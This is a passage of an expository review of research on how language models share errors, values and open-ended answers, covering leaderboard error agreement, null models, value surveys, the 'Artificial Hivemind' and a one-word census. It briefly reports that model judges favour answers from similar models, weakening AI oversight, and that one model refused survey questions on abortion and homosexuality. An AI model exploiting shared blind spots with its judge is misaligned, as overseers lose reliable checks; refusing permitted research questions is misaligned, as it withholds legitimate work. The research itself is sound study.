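A group that makes up one in a thousand people has a 37% chance of being missing from a random sample of 1,000 people, and less than a 1% chance with a sample of 5,000. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample may work poorly for its members, and retraining on the same sample won't help. Web corpora are so large that chance alone would hardly ever leave out a whole group. But a filter can remove a group from a corpus of any size, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier comes close to removing all African American Language.

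### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in published results from two leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers 349 models, nearly all open-weight, and about 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covers 71 models, including commercial ones, and about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. For each pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Because this measure, called error agreement, ignores correct answers, two good models don't look alike just because both are usually right.

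| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average error agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Error agreement if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of coming from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | not recorded |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

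All pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would have by picking answers at random. Some of the pairs that agreed most were unexpected. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two.

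Sharing a company or an architecture explains only a small part of the agreement between models' errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that share neither still have an error agreement of about 40%, three times the level expected by chance.

The regression did not include training corpus as a variable, and few of the developers on these leaderboards have published their corpora. Models from the same company or with the same architecture often share training data, so part of the effect attributed to company and architecture in the table may come from the data, and the regression can't separate them.

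The effect of accuracy is the most worrying, because it suggests that better models will have more errors in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability each model gives to each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the chance that two models give the same answer, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the chance for two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Subtracting *c*<sub>exp</sub> matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

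The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. *κ* was higher in the more accurate groups on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it.

Shared errors make models less reliable as judges of one another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B mark free-form answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

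### Simulated hiring with real models

Kim and colleagues also tested the theories about hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for each of 30 real job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms using different models each interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the low ratings were correct.

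Another simulation had a fixed number of jobs, as in Peng and Garg's theory, and its results matched their predictions. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got it at firms they preferred, but the best-qualified applicants were less likely to be hired at all. The firms did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models had more similar errors than a random selection, because their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

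### Forecasts and rough estimates

Multiple-choice tests show whether two models picked the same option. Numerical answers can also show whether both were too high or both too low.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events that forecasters had debated on the website Metaculus. The error on each question is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each pair of models, the errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Because the events were in the past, the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks, and without them the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as before.

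Leaks are not the main problem with this result. Each pair of errors contains the same outcome, which by itself makes them correlate. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two models give forecasts unrelated to the outcomes or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors would be

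$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

This is higher than any of the correlations that Spiro found. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions. The forecasting study is therefore weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) avoid this problem in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and measured the errors in powers of ten. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. The researchers removed this trend, which also removes most of the effect of measuring every model's error against the same true answer. The models' average errors on each question still had correlations of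 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other models.

As a result, combining answers helped very little. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6%, and no mixture beat the most accurate model.

Difficulty alone would explain large errors, but not why different models err in the same direction. The models may have learned the same wrong figures, or the questions may mislead any sensible person in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their data can't distinguish these causes. Mistakes in the answer key are a third possible cause, but the team suspected them in only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions made little difference.

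### How much agreement to expect by chance

Every claim that models agree too much depends on a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. The simplest null model uses only their accuracy. If two independent models are each right on 80% of questions, both will be wrong on

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

of them. Now suppose that half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has a 60% chance on the other half. Each is still right on 80% overall, but both are wrong on

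$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 8\%$$

Joint failures have doubled although the models have no influence on each other and nothing in common except the test. In Bommasani and colleagues' terms, *H* is 2. More generally, if *e* is the chance of error on a particular question and is the same for both models, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \bar{e}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

so any variation in difficulty increases joint failures.

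Kim and colleagues' measure is less affected by this because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. But it assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, and exam writers try to include wrong answers that look right. Suppose that one wrong answer on a four-option question attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two split the rest equally. When two independent models both got the question wrong, they would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on HELM.

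Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for both difficulty and tempting answers with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model *j* is right on item *i* as

$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability, *d<sub>i</sub>* is how easy the item is, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how much ability helps with it. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The team treated each possible answer as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong answer could count as a difficult one to reject.

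They applied this to the same two leaderboards. When they assumed all items were equally easy, the models' errors looked strongly correlated. When they let easiness vary between items, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and inferred that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues instead examined how much excess similarity there is.

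Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, which is implausible for models from one company. The correlation appeared as the team added other companies' models. If every model in a sample fails a question, the method can't distinguish a shared weakness from a hard question. Researchers can tell that the failure is particular to the group only if the sample also includes a different kind of model that answers correctly.

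Jo and colleagues therefore leave open whether the HELM models are independent or so similar that the method can't detect the similarity. The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face models, which are more varied. They form two clusters that match their developer and model family rather than their accuracy or the subjects they are good at. The team concludes that these models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty.

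Jo and colleagues prove that for any set of results there is a null model complicated enough to make the language models look independent. They advise researchers to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement need no explanation, and to check whether their conclusion holds under several reasonable null models.

### Excess agreement in other tests

Two studies suggest that tempting answers and difficulty don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. One of them, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), tested 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Pairs shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicts, and the excess was about 14% of the largest possible.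 However, the calculation appears to use each model's overall error rate, so differences in difficulty between questions could explain part of the excess.

Tieman and Markou used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' writing had in common. The least similar pairs had about half the excess of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167), even though the writing samples came from open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks.

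*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that sort political texts into categories. On average, two chatbot-type models both misclassified 52% of the texts that at least one of them got wrong. That share would be about 13% if their errors were unrelated. The errors of RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model, overlapped much less with the others', at 24% on one task and 27% on another. All the models classified the same texts, so difficulty that affects every model equally can't explain why the chatbot-type models' errors overlapped more with one another than with RoBERTa's.

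Models can also agree on multiple-choice tests for reasons unrelated to what they know. Two weak models that both tend to guess "A" will share many wrong answers even if they have no beliefs in common. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended almost entirely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

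### Shared text, hard questions or a common picture of the world

Shared training data is one of several possible reasons for the remaining agreement, and its effect is hard to separate from that of question difficulty. A question is often hard for language models because the web contains little about its subject or repeats a mistake about it. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. Four independent models with equal error rates would do this only if each was wrong about half the time. Under item response theory, these would probably count as hard questions, though they might be easy for a model trained on linguists' field notes.

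The statistical correction therefore can't rule out the influence of a shared source. If every web corpus repeats the same misconception and every model learns it, the correction attributes the shared error entirely to the question's difficulty. To detect such an error, researchers would have to include a model trained on different text, such as the Common Pile.

So far, the choice of web corpus seems to have little effect on which mistakes models make. DataDecide models trained on different corpora had safety failures almost as similar as those of models trained on the same corpus. That result concerns small models' responses to harmful requests, not factual questions, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies agree on wrong answers nearly as often as models from the same company. Training on other models' answers could also spread errors between companies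 that use different corpora.

A rival explanation is that accurate models resemble one another because they are all approaching the same correct picture of the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis". A neural network represents each text or image as a long list of numbers, so researchers can compare two networks by checking whether items with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. Huh and colleagues found that more capable networks match better, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. Kim and colleagues suggest that these internal similarities may help explain the models' shared errors.

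This hypothesis explains agreement on right answers better than agreement on wrong ones, because models that all represented the world correctly would make no mistakes. To explain shared errors, we also have to assume that the models reason in similar ways from the same incomplete evidence. For example, good estimators who have never heard of a particular, unusually small cathedral will all overestimate its height.

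Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose that 3% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two independent models otherwise make random errors. If each model knows the true answer to 70% of the questions, they will give the same answer on about 40% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each knows 85%, that figure rises to about 60%, because a larger share of their "errors" are correct answers that the key marks wrong. This may explain some of the rise in agreement that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found among better models. Rechecking the questions that the best models all miss would show how much.

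Comparing models with people could help to show whether the errors come from human writing. Spiro averaged the forecasting errors in each of five subject areas, such as technology and health. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the averages for Metaculus's human forecasters had a correlation of 0.87 with those for the models, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, and for questions resolved after the release it was −0.28. People and models also faced the same unexpected outcomes, which would push both sets of errors in the same direction even if the models had never read a human forecast.

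## Whether different models hold the same values and give the same open-ended answers

Many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or what metaphor to use for time, have no right answer and many reasonable ones. If different companies' models still give the same answers, the reason can't be the difficulty of the question or mistakes in an answer key, as it can be with exams. Researchers have looked for this kind of agreement in models' values and in their open-ended answers.

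### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured models' preferences by asking which of two outcomes they would prefer, rather than asking them to describe their values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, they presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

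There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the team asked only about the most informative ones and fitted a score to every outcome. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>²*. The probability *P* of choosing *x* over *y* depends on the gap *g* between their averages and on their combined spread *s*:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right), \qquad g = \mu_x-\mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

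Φ is the same function as in item response theory.

The team fitted these scores for 23 models and compared them. Pairs of models that did better on MMLU, the academic exam, had more similar fitted scores. On a separate list of 150 American policy proposals, most models again clustered closely. The team links this to earlier reports that models lean left. Ceron and colleagues later found the same lean in Olmo 3 and Falcon2.

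Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because they are pretrained on overlapping data. This is a hypothesis, since they compared finished models and did not vary the corpus. Most of the models' developers have not published their corpora either.

Part of the trend could come from measurement error. In the same study, weaker models chose less consistently and were more often close to indifferent, so their scores contain more noise, and noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Let *ρ* be a model's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. The measured correlation between models *A* and *B* is then roughly

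$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

Suppose the true correlation between any two models' preferences is 0.8. Two weak models, each with a reliability of 0.5, would show a correlation of 0.4, and two strong ones, each with a reliability of 0.95, would show 0.76. Similarity would seem to rise with capability even though the models' preferences had grown no closer. Noise also lowers cosine similarity, which the team used instead of correlation. Repeating the survey on each model would show how reliable its scores are.

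The comparison also doesn't show how similar two people's scores would be. If a list includes both good outcomes and terrible ones, almost any two respondents will agree to some extent.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to famous people, companies and countries. The center asks each model, for example, which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. It then converts the model's choices into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. The dashboard covers recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes these models' rankings as nearly identical.

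Models' agreement about famous people may reflect those people's reputations more than any values of the models' own. A model learns how people write about a politician, and any large sample of the web will contain much the same reputation. Models could therefore agree because their training data came from the web, even if they had no training files in common.

### Ten models, 47 people and 3,000 dilemmas

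*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. The researchers took 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions that express the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, power and benevolence.

In one example, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old son will spend a day at the home of his father's new girlfriend, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle.

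The team turned the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each and put them to five American and five Chinese models. A model's profile is how often it chose the action for each of ten values. The profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00.

However, the average profile of 47 American participants also correlated with the models' average at 0.99. By this measure, the models are about as close to the average participant as they are to one another. The design of the questions may explain this. If the action that stands for power usually sounds pushy and the one for benevolence usually sounds sensible, almost any large set of answers will produce similar totals, and a model only has to recognise sensible advice to match the others.

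Individual participants varied much more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the uniformity of the models, but the comparison is uneven. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions in five different wordings, whereas each participant answered about 107. Each value was an option in only about 43 of those, so the margin of error for how often a participant chooses it can be as large as

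$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{43}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points. Participants who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. Two people with identical values could therefore end up with noticeably different profiles. Chance is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so some of the differences between people are probably real. Giving each model the same 107 questions as one participant would make the comparison fairer.

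The correlations also don't measure how strongly a respondent favours each value, and the models' scores were more extreme than the participants'. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that most leading models are closest to the same typical human profile, which lies at the edge of the human range. The correlations also don't show which dilemmas produced the totals. Two models that each chose security in half of 1,000 dilemmas would have the same total even if they chose it in opposite halves.

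None of the ten models has a published pretraining corpus, so this study can't link their agreement to shared data. Huang and colleagues attribute it to post-training, while Mazeika and colleagues attribute a similar pattern to pretraining, but neither team tested its explanation. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the Reddit posts. If so, it may have included the replies too.

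A smaller study also found similar preferences in different companies' models. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5,728 other two-option dilemmas from Reddit. All three models chose options representing exploration and growth more often than those representing benevolence and connection, which ranked last. Swapping the order of the options left 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

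On the other hand, the models in Huang and colleagues' study rated benevolence among their highest values on a questionnaire. The dilemmas may explain the contrast, because on a forum about friendship, choosing connection may often mean keeping a friend whom the writer has just complained about. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with people's.

### Conflicts that separate the developers

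Models differ more when a request forces them to give up one value for another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in Claude's conversations. They drew random pairs of these values and had AI models write requests in which the two conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

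Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the team used these scales to score the replies. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Many of the differences were between companies. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for a few values, including social equity and business effectiveness.

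These counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the team designed the requests to provoke disagreement. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so one unusual model is enough to put a scenario among the 220,000. Still, the models disagreed in tens of thousands of specific conflicts, which you could easily miss by comparing ten average scores.

Post-training probably contributes to the differences between companies, since each developer trains its assistants to follow its own guidelines. Values can also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values that different Claude models express in real conversations, and notes that each model had slightly different character training.

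Newer models also agree on some questions and disagree on others. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked several of them about AI strategy and the long-term future, in an exploratory test that cost less than $20 to run. They gave similar answers to many questions, such as which causes deserve priority. Their answers differed more on human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and on how to enforce a pause in AI development.

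### How far wording changes the answers

A survey can compare models' values only if the same model gives roughly the same answers each time. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values. They put the questions to 12 models in 30 versions, which differed in tone and in how they described the imaginary respondent. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated

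$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first term in the numerator measures how much a model's answer varies when it is given the same prompt repeatedly, and the second measures how much it varies between prompts. The denominator is the spread between models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

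The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B only 0.11 units. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused questions about whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable.

A high ratio can mean that a model's answers are noisy, or that the models hardly differ. If all 12 gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be large even with very little noise. So the result is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but it isn't evidence against their being alike. All ten models that had a position were in the self-expression half of the map, which Nguyen and Ahmad regard as a robust sign of Western bias.

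The exact positions are much less informative. GPT-4o is 0.8 units from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but 3.1 from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Qwen2.5-7B is 4.8 units from Qwen2.5-3B. Models from the same developer can be further apart than models from rival developers, even though they presumably learned from much of the same text.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that superficial changes in format, such as reversing the order of the options, often shift a model's answers more than cultural differences shift people's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the choice of prompting method can make models look more or less similar to people than they are. A model's answers can also match people's on average without correlating with each other the way people's answers do.

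Models' answers seem more stable on advice dilemmas than on questionnaires. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, scores varied by about 2.5% on the dilemmas and 9.3% on the questionnaire. But the two methods gave quite different value profiles, with a correlation of only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the advice it will give.

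### The Artificial Hivemind

Open-ended writing gives models far more freedom than a survey. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at settings that leave a lot of the word choice to chance.

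To compare the answers, the team used an OpenAI model that converts a text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists **u** and **v** is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The similarity between two texts is 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a collection of iPhone cases.

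In the best-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models' answers remain unclear because developers keep their training details private. They mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic text as possible explanations, and call for research into whether pretraining data, post-training or something else is responsible.

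### One dominant metaphor and a stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers and record what each compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors.

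The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, not two clusters. The team found the same pattern in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, where 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving.

This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in answers that offered a list. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. The team also calculated an effective number of metaphors from the share *s<sub>i</sub>* of each one:

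$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big)$$

Two equally common metaphors would give a value of 2, and the 617 answers gave 1.86. Time was an unusually favourable example, though, because its answers were among the least varied across the 12 topics the team tried.

The second criticism is that two answers can exceed the 0.8 similarity threshold while expressing different ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a length and tone, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how the team decided which ideas were different.

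The remaining effect is smaller but real. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs that expressed different ideas. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so this is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself.

Jiang and colleagues also found evidence that different models resemble each other. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if no two models had anything in common, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is hard to interpret because nobody has measured what 25 independent writers would produce.

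Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people but discarded the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. A comparison with human answers could change the interpretation of the models' answers. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that favour the image may be accurately copying a human habit.

The team also showed that prompts can make answers more varied. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling images more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But many more answers were hard to sort, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly.

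A one-sentence instruction can get the models to produce some unusual metaphors, which would hardly be possible if filters had removed them all from the training data. The models have evidently learned some alternatives that they seldom use by default.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh avoided the problems of similarity scores by asking for a single word. The census put each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, usually eight times. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, ignoring trivial differences such as plurals and spelling. Nearly all the models produced usable answers to every prompt.

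In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. The models chose oak as a tree and a hammer as a tool 95% of the time, and the Sahara as a desert 99% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Even when the models were told only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Oak was still the first tree named in 95% of answers when models weren't told to use one word, so that instruction wasn't the main cause of the agreement. The 87 models from major laboratories agreed slightly more than the full group, so small models weren't responsible either.

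The census also has a human comparison, which the Hivemind study lacks. For 20 categories, Parikh took the first example each student listed in an older survey of American students. The most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among students, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 31% | 95% |
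| Doctor, as an occupation | 33% | 32% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| United States, as a country | 66% | 0.2% |

By these figures, two people chosen at random would both say "oak" about 10% of the time, and two models chosen at random would do so about 90% of the time. Each model answered eight times, so repeated answers from the same model account for some of the 69%. But when Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer still had a 75% share among models, compared with 34% among people. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

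The comparison is inexact because the students were listing several examples and the survey dates from around 2004. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The census is better evidence of unusual agreement than the metaphor test, but only for very short answers.

Models that avoid the favourite answer often agree on the second choice. On the question about condiments, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. Asking 44 of the models for an unusual fruit raised the number of different answers from four to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian, so a prompt can evidently move models from one favourite to another.

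Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12%, but they averaged 63%. However, language models predict words in context, so a word's general frequency is a crude measure of how likely they are to choose it. Counting how often each tree follows phrases like "a tree such as" in an open corpus would be a better test.

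### Looking for the cause in pretraining or tuning

The models in the census come from many developers, few of whom have published their pretraining data. Parikh found that models from the same family share some rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match on unusual answers was a model from the same family. About 43 would be expected if models in a family shared only a general tendency to avoid common answers. Models in a family may share pretraining data, but they usually share tuning data too.

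Base models already favour many of the same words, as Fortier and colleagues found for metaphors, and instruction tuning then makes models choose those words more often. Later training can also reduce this agreement. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories, and v3.2 is among the least conventional models in the census.

Parikh could look for the source of "serendipity" in published data, which is rarely possible. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples, but some of those 395 include an imaginary random-word tool that returns it more often than any other word. A model trained without any public web corpus could still pick up this habit from tuning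 data. The examples can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Olmo 3 7B didn't produce the word in 50 attempts at any stage, and further training made it rarer in the larger model.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining influences models' values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech to study how open models balance competing aims. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects on that balance than the choice of feedback data or training method. This is consistent with the differences that Christian and colleagues traced to the Llama and Gemma base models.

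## What national curricula and literary syllabuses show about teaching everyone the same material

Comparing a shared corpus to a national curriculum assumes that pupils who study the same material come to think alike. Governments have often acted on that belief. Economists who measured some of the results found small effects on pupils' opinions, and some policies had the opposite of the intended effect.

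### What England's curriculum fixes

England and Wales adopted their National Curriculum under the *Education Reform Act 1988*. The Act makes mathematics, English and science the core subjects, and adds others such as history, geography and technology. It divides compulsory schooling into four key stages, the first three of which end at about 7, 11 and 14. For each subject and stage, the education minister may set:

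- attainment targets, which are what pupils should know, understand and be able to do by the end
- programmes of study, which are what schools must teach
- assessment arrangements, which are how schools find out what pupils have achieved.

The minister can revise all of this whenever it seems "necessary or expedient". Courses that lead to an outside qualification also need official approval, so the state has some control over examinations. But the Act covers only state-maintained schools, and it bars the minister from setting how many hours they spend on any part of the programme. It also sets no order of topics within a stage, which can last four years.

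Two English schools can meet the same curriculum target with different books and different amounts of time. The builders of a web corpus instead fix the exact wording of every page and how many times each page appears, but they don't specify what a model should know by the end. Developers who train on all of FineWeb-Edu therefore use the same text in the same proportions.

### Guillory on the canon and the syllabus

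In the 1980s, people at American universities argued about whose books belonged on required reading lists. The literary scholar John Guillory thought both sides had misunderstood the problem. In *Cultural Capital* (1993), he called the canon an "imaginary totality" because nobody has read all of it and no complete, agreed list has ever existed. Students instead encounter a syllabus, a short selection that a particular institution teaches.

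As Snyder (1994) explains in a review, Guillory wanted to move the argument from representation to the distribution of what he calls cultural capital, the knowledge and ways of reading that mark a person as educated. Schools give it to some people and not others, so who gets to study a book may matter more than whether its author represents a social group.

Guillory also questioned the idea that choosing texts means choosing values. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Allegories of Multiculturalism* (2013) summarises his argument that Homer's values have become very faint after thousands of years, and that teachers who assign Homer have different aims from his. The books on Stanford University's Western Culture list also contained conflicting views on fundamental questions, though the course title made them look like a single tradition.

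This is a good reason not to infer a model's values from a list of its datasets. Another of Guillory's arguments applies less well to corpora. Guillory held that a syllabus is made by selecting books rather than eliminating them, so leaving a book off the list is unlike excluding a person from society. A lecturer who picks 15 books has not rejected every other book in the library. But FineWeb started with nearly everything in the crawl and then removed pages by rule, so complaints about exclusion fit a web filter better than a reading list. The Pile is closer to a syllabus because it was assembled from 22 chosen collections.

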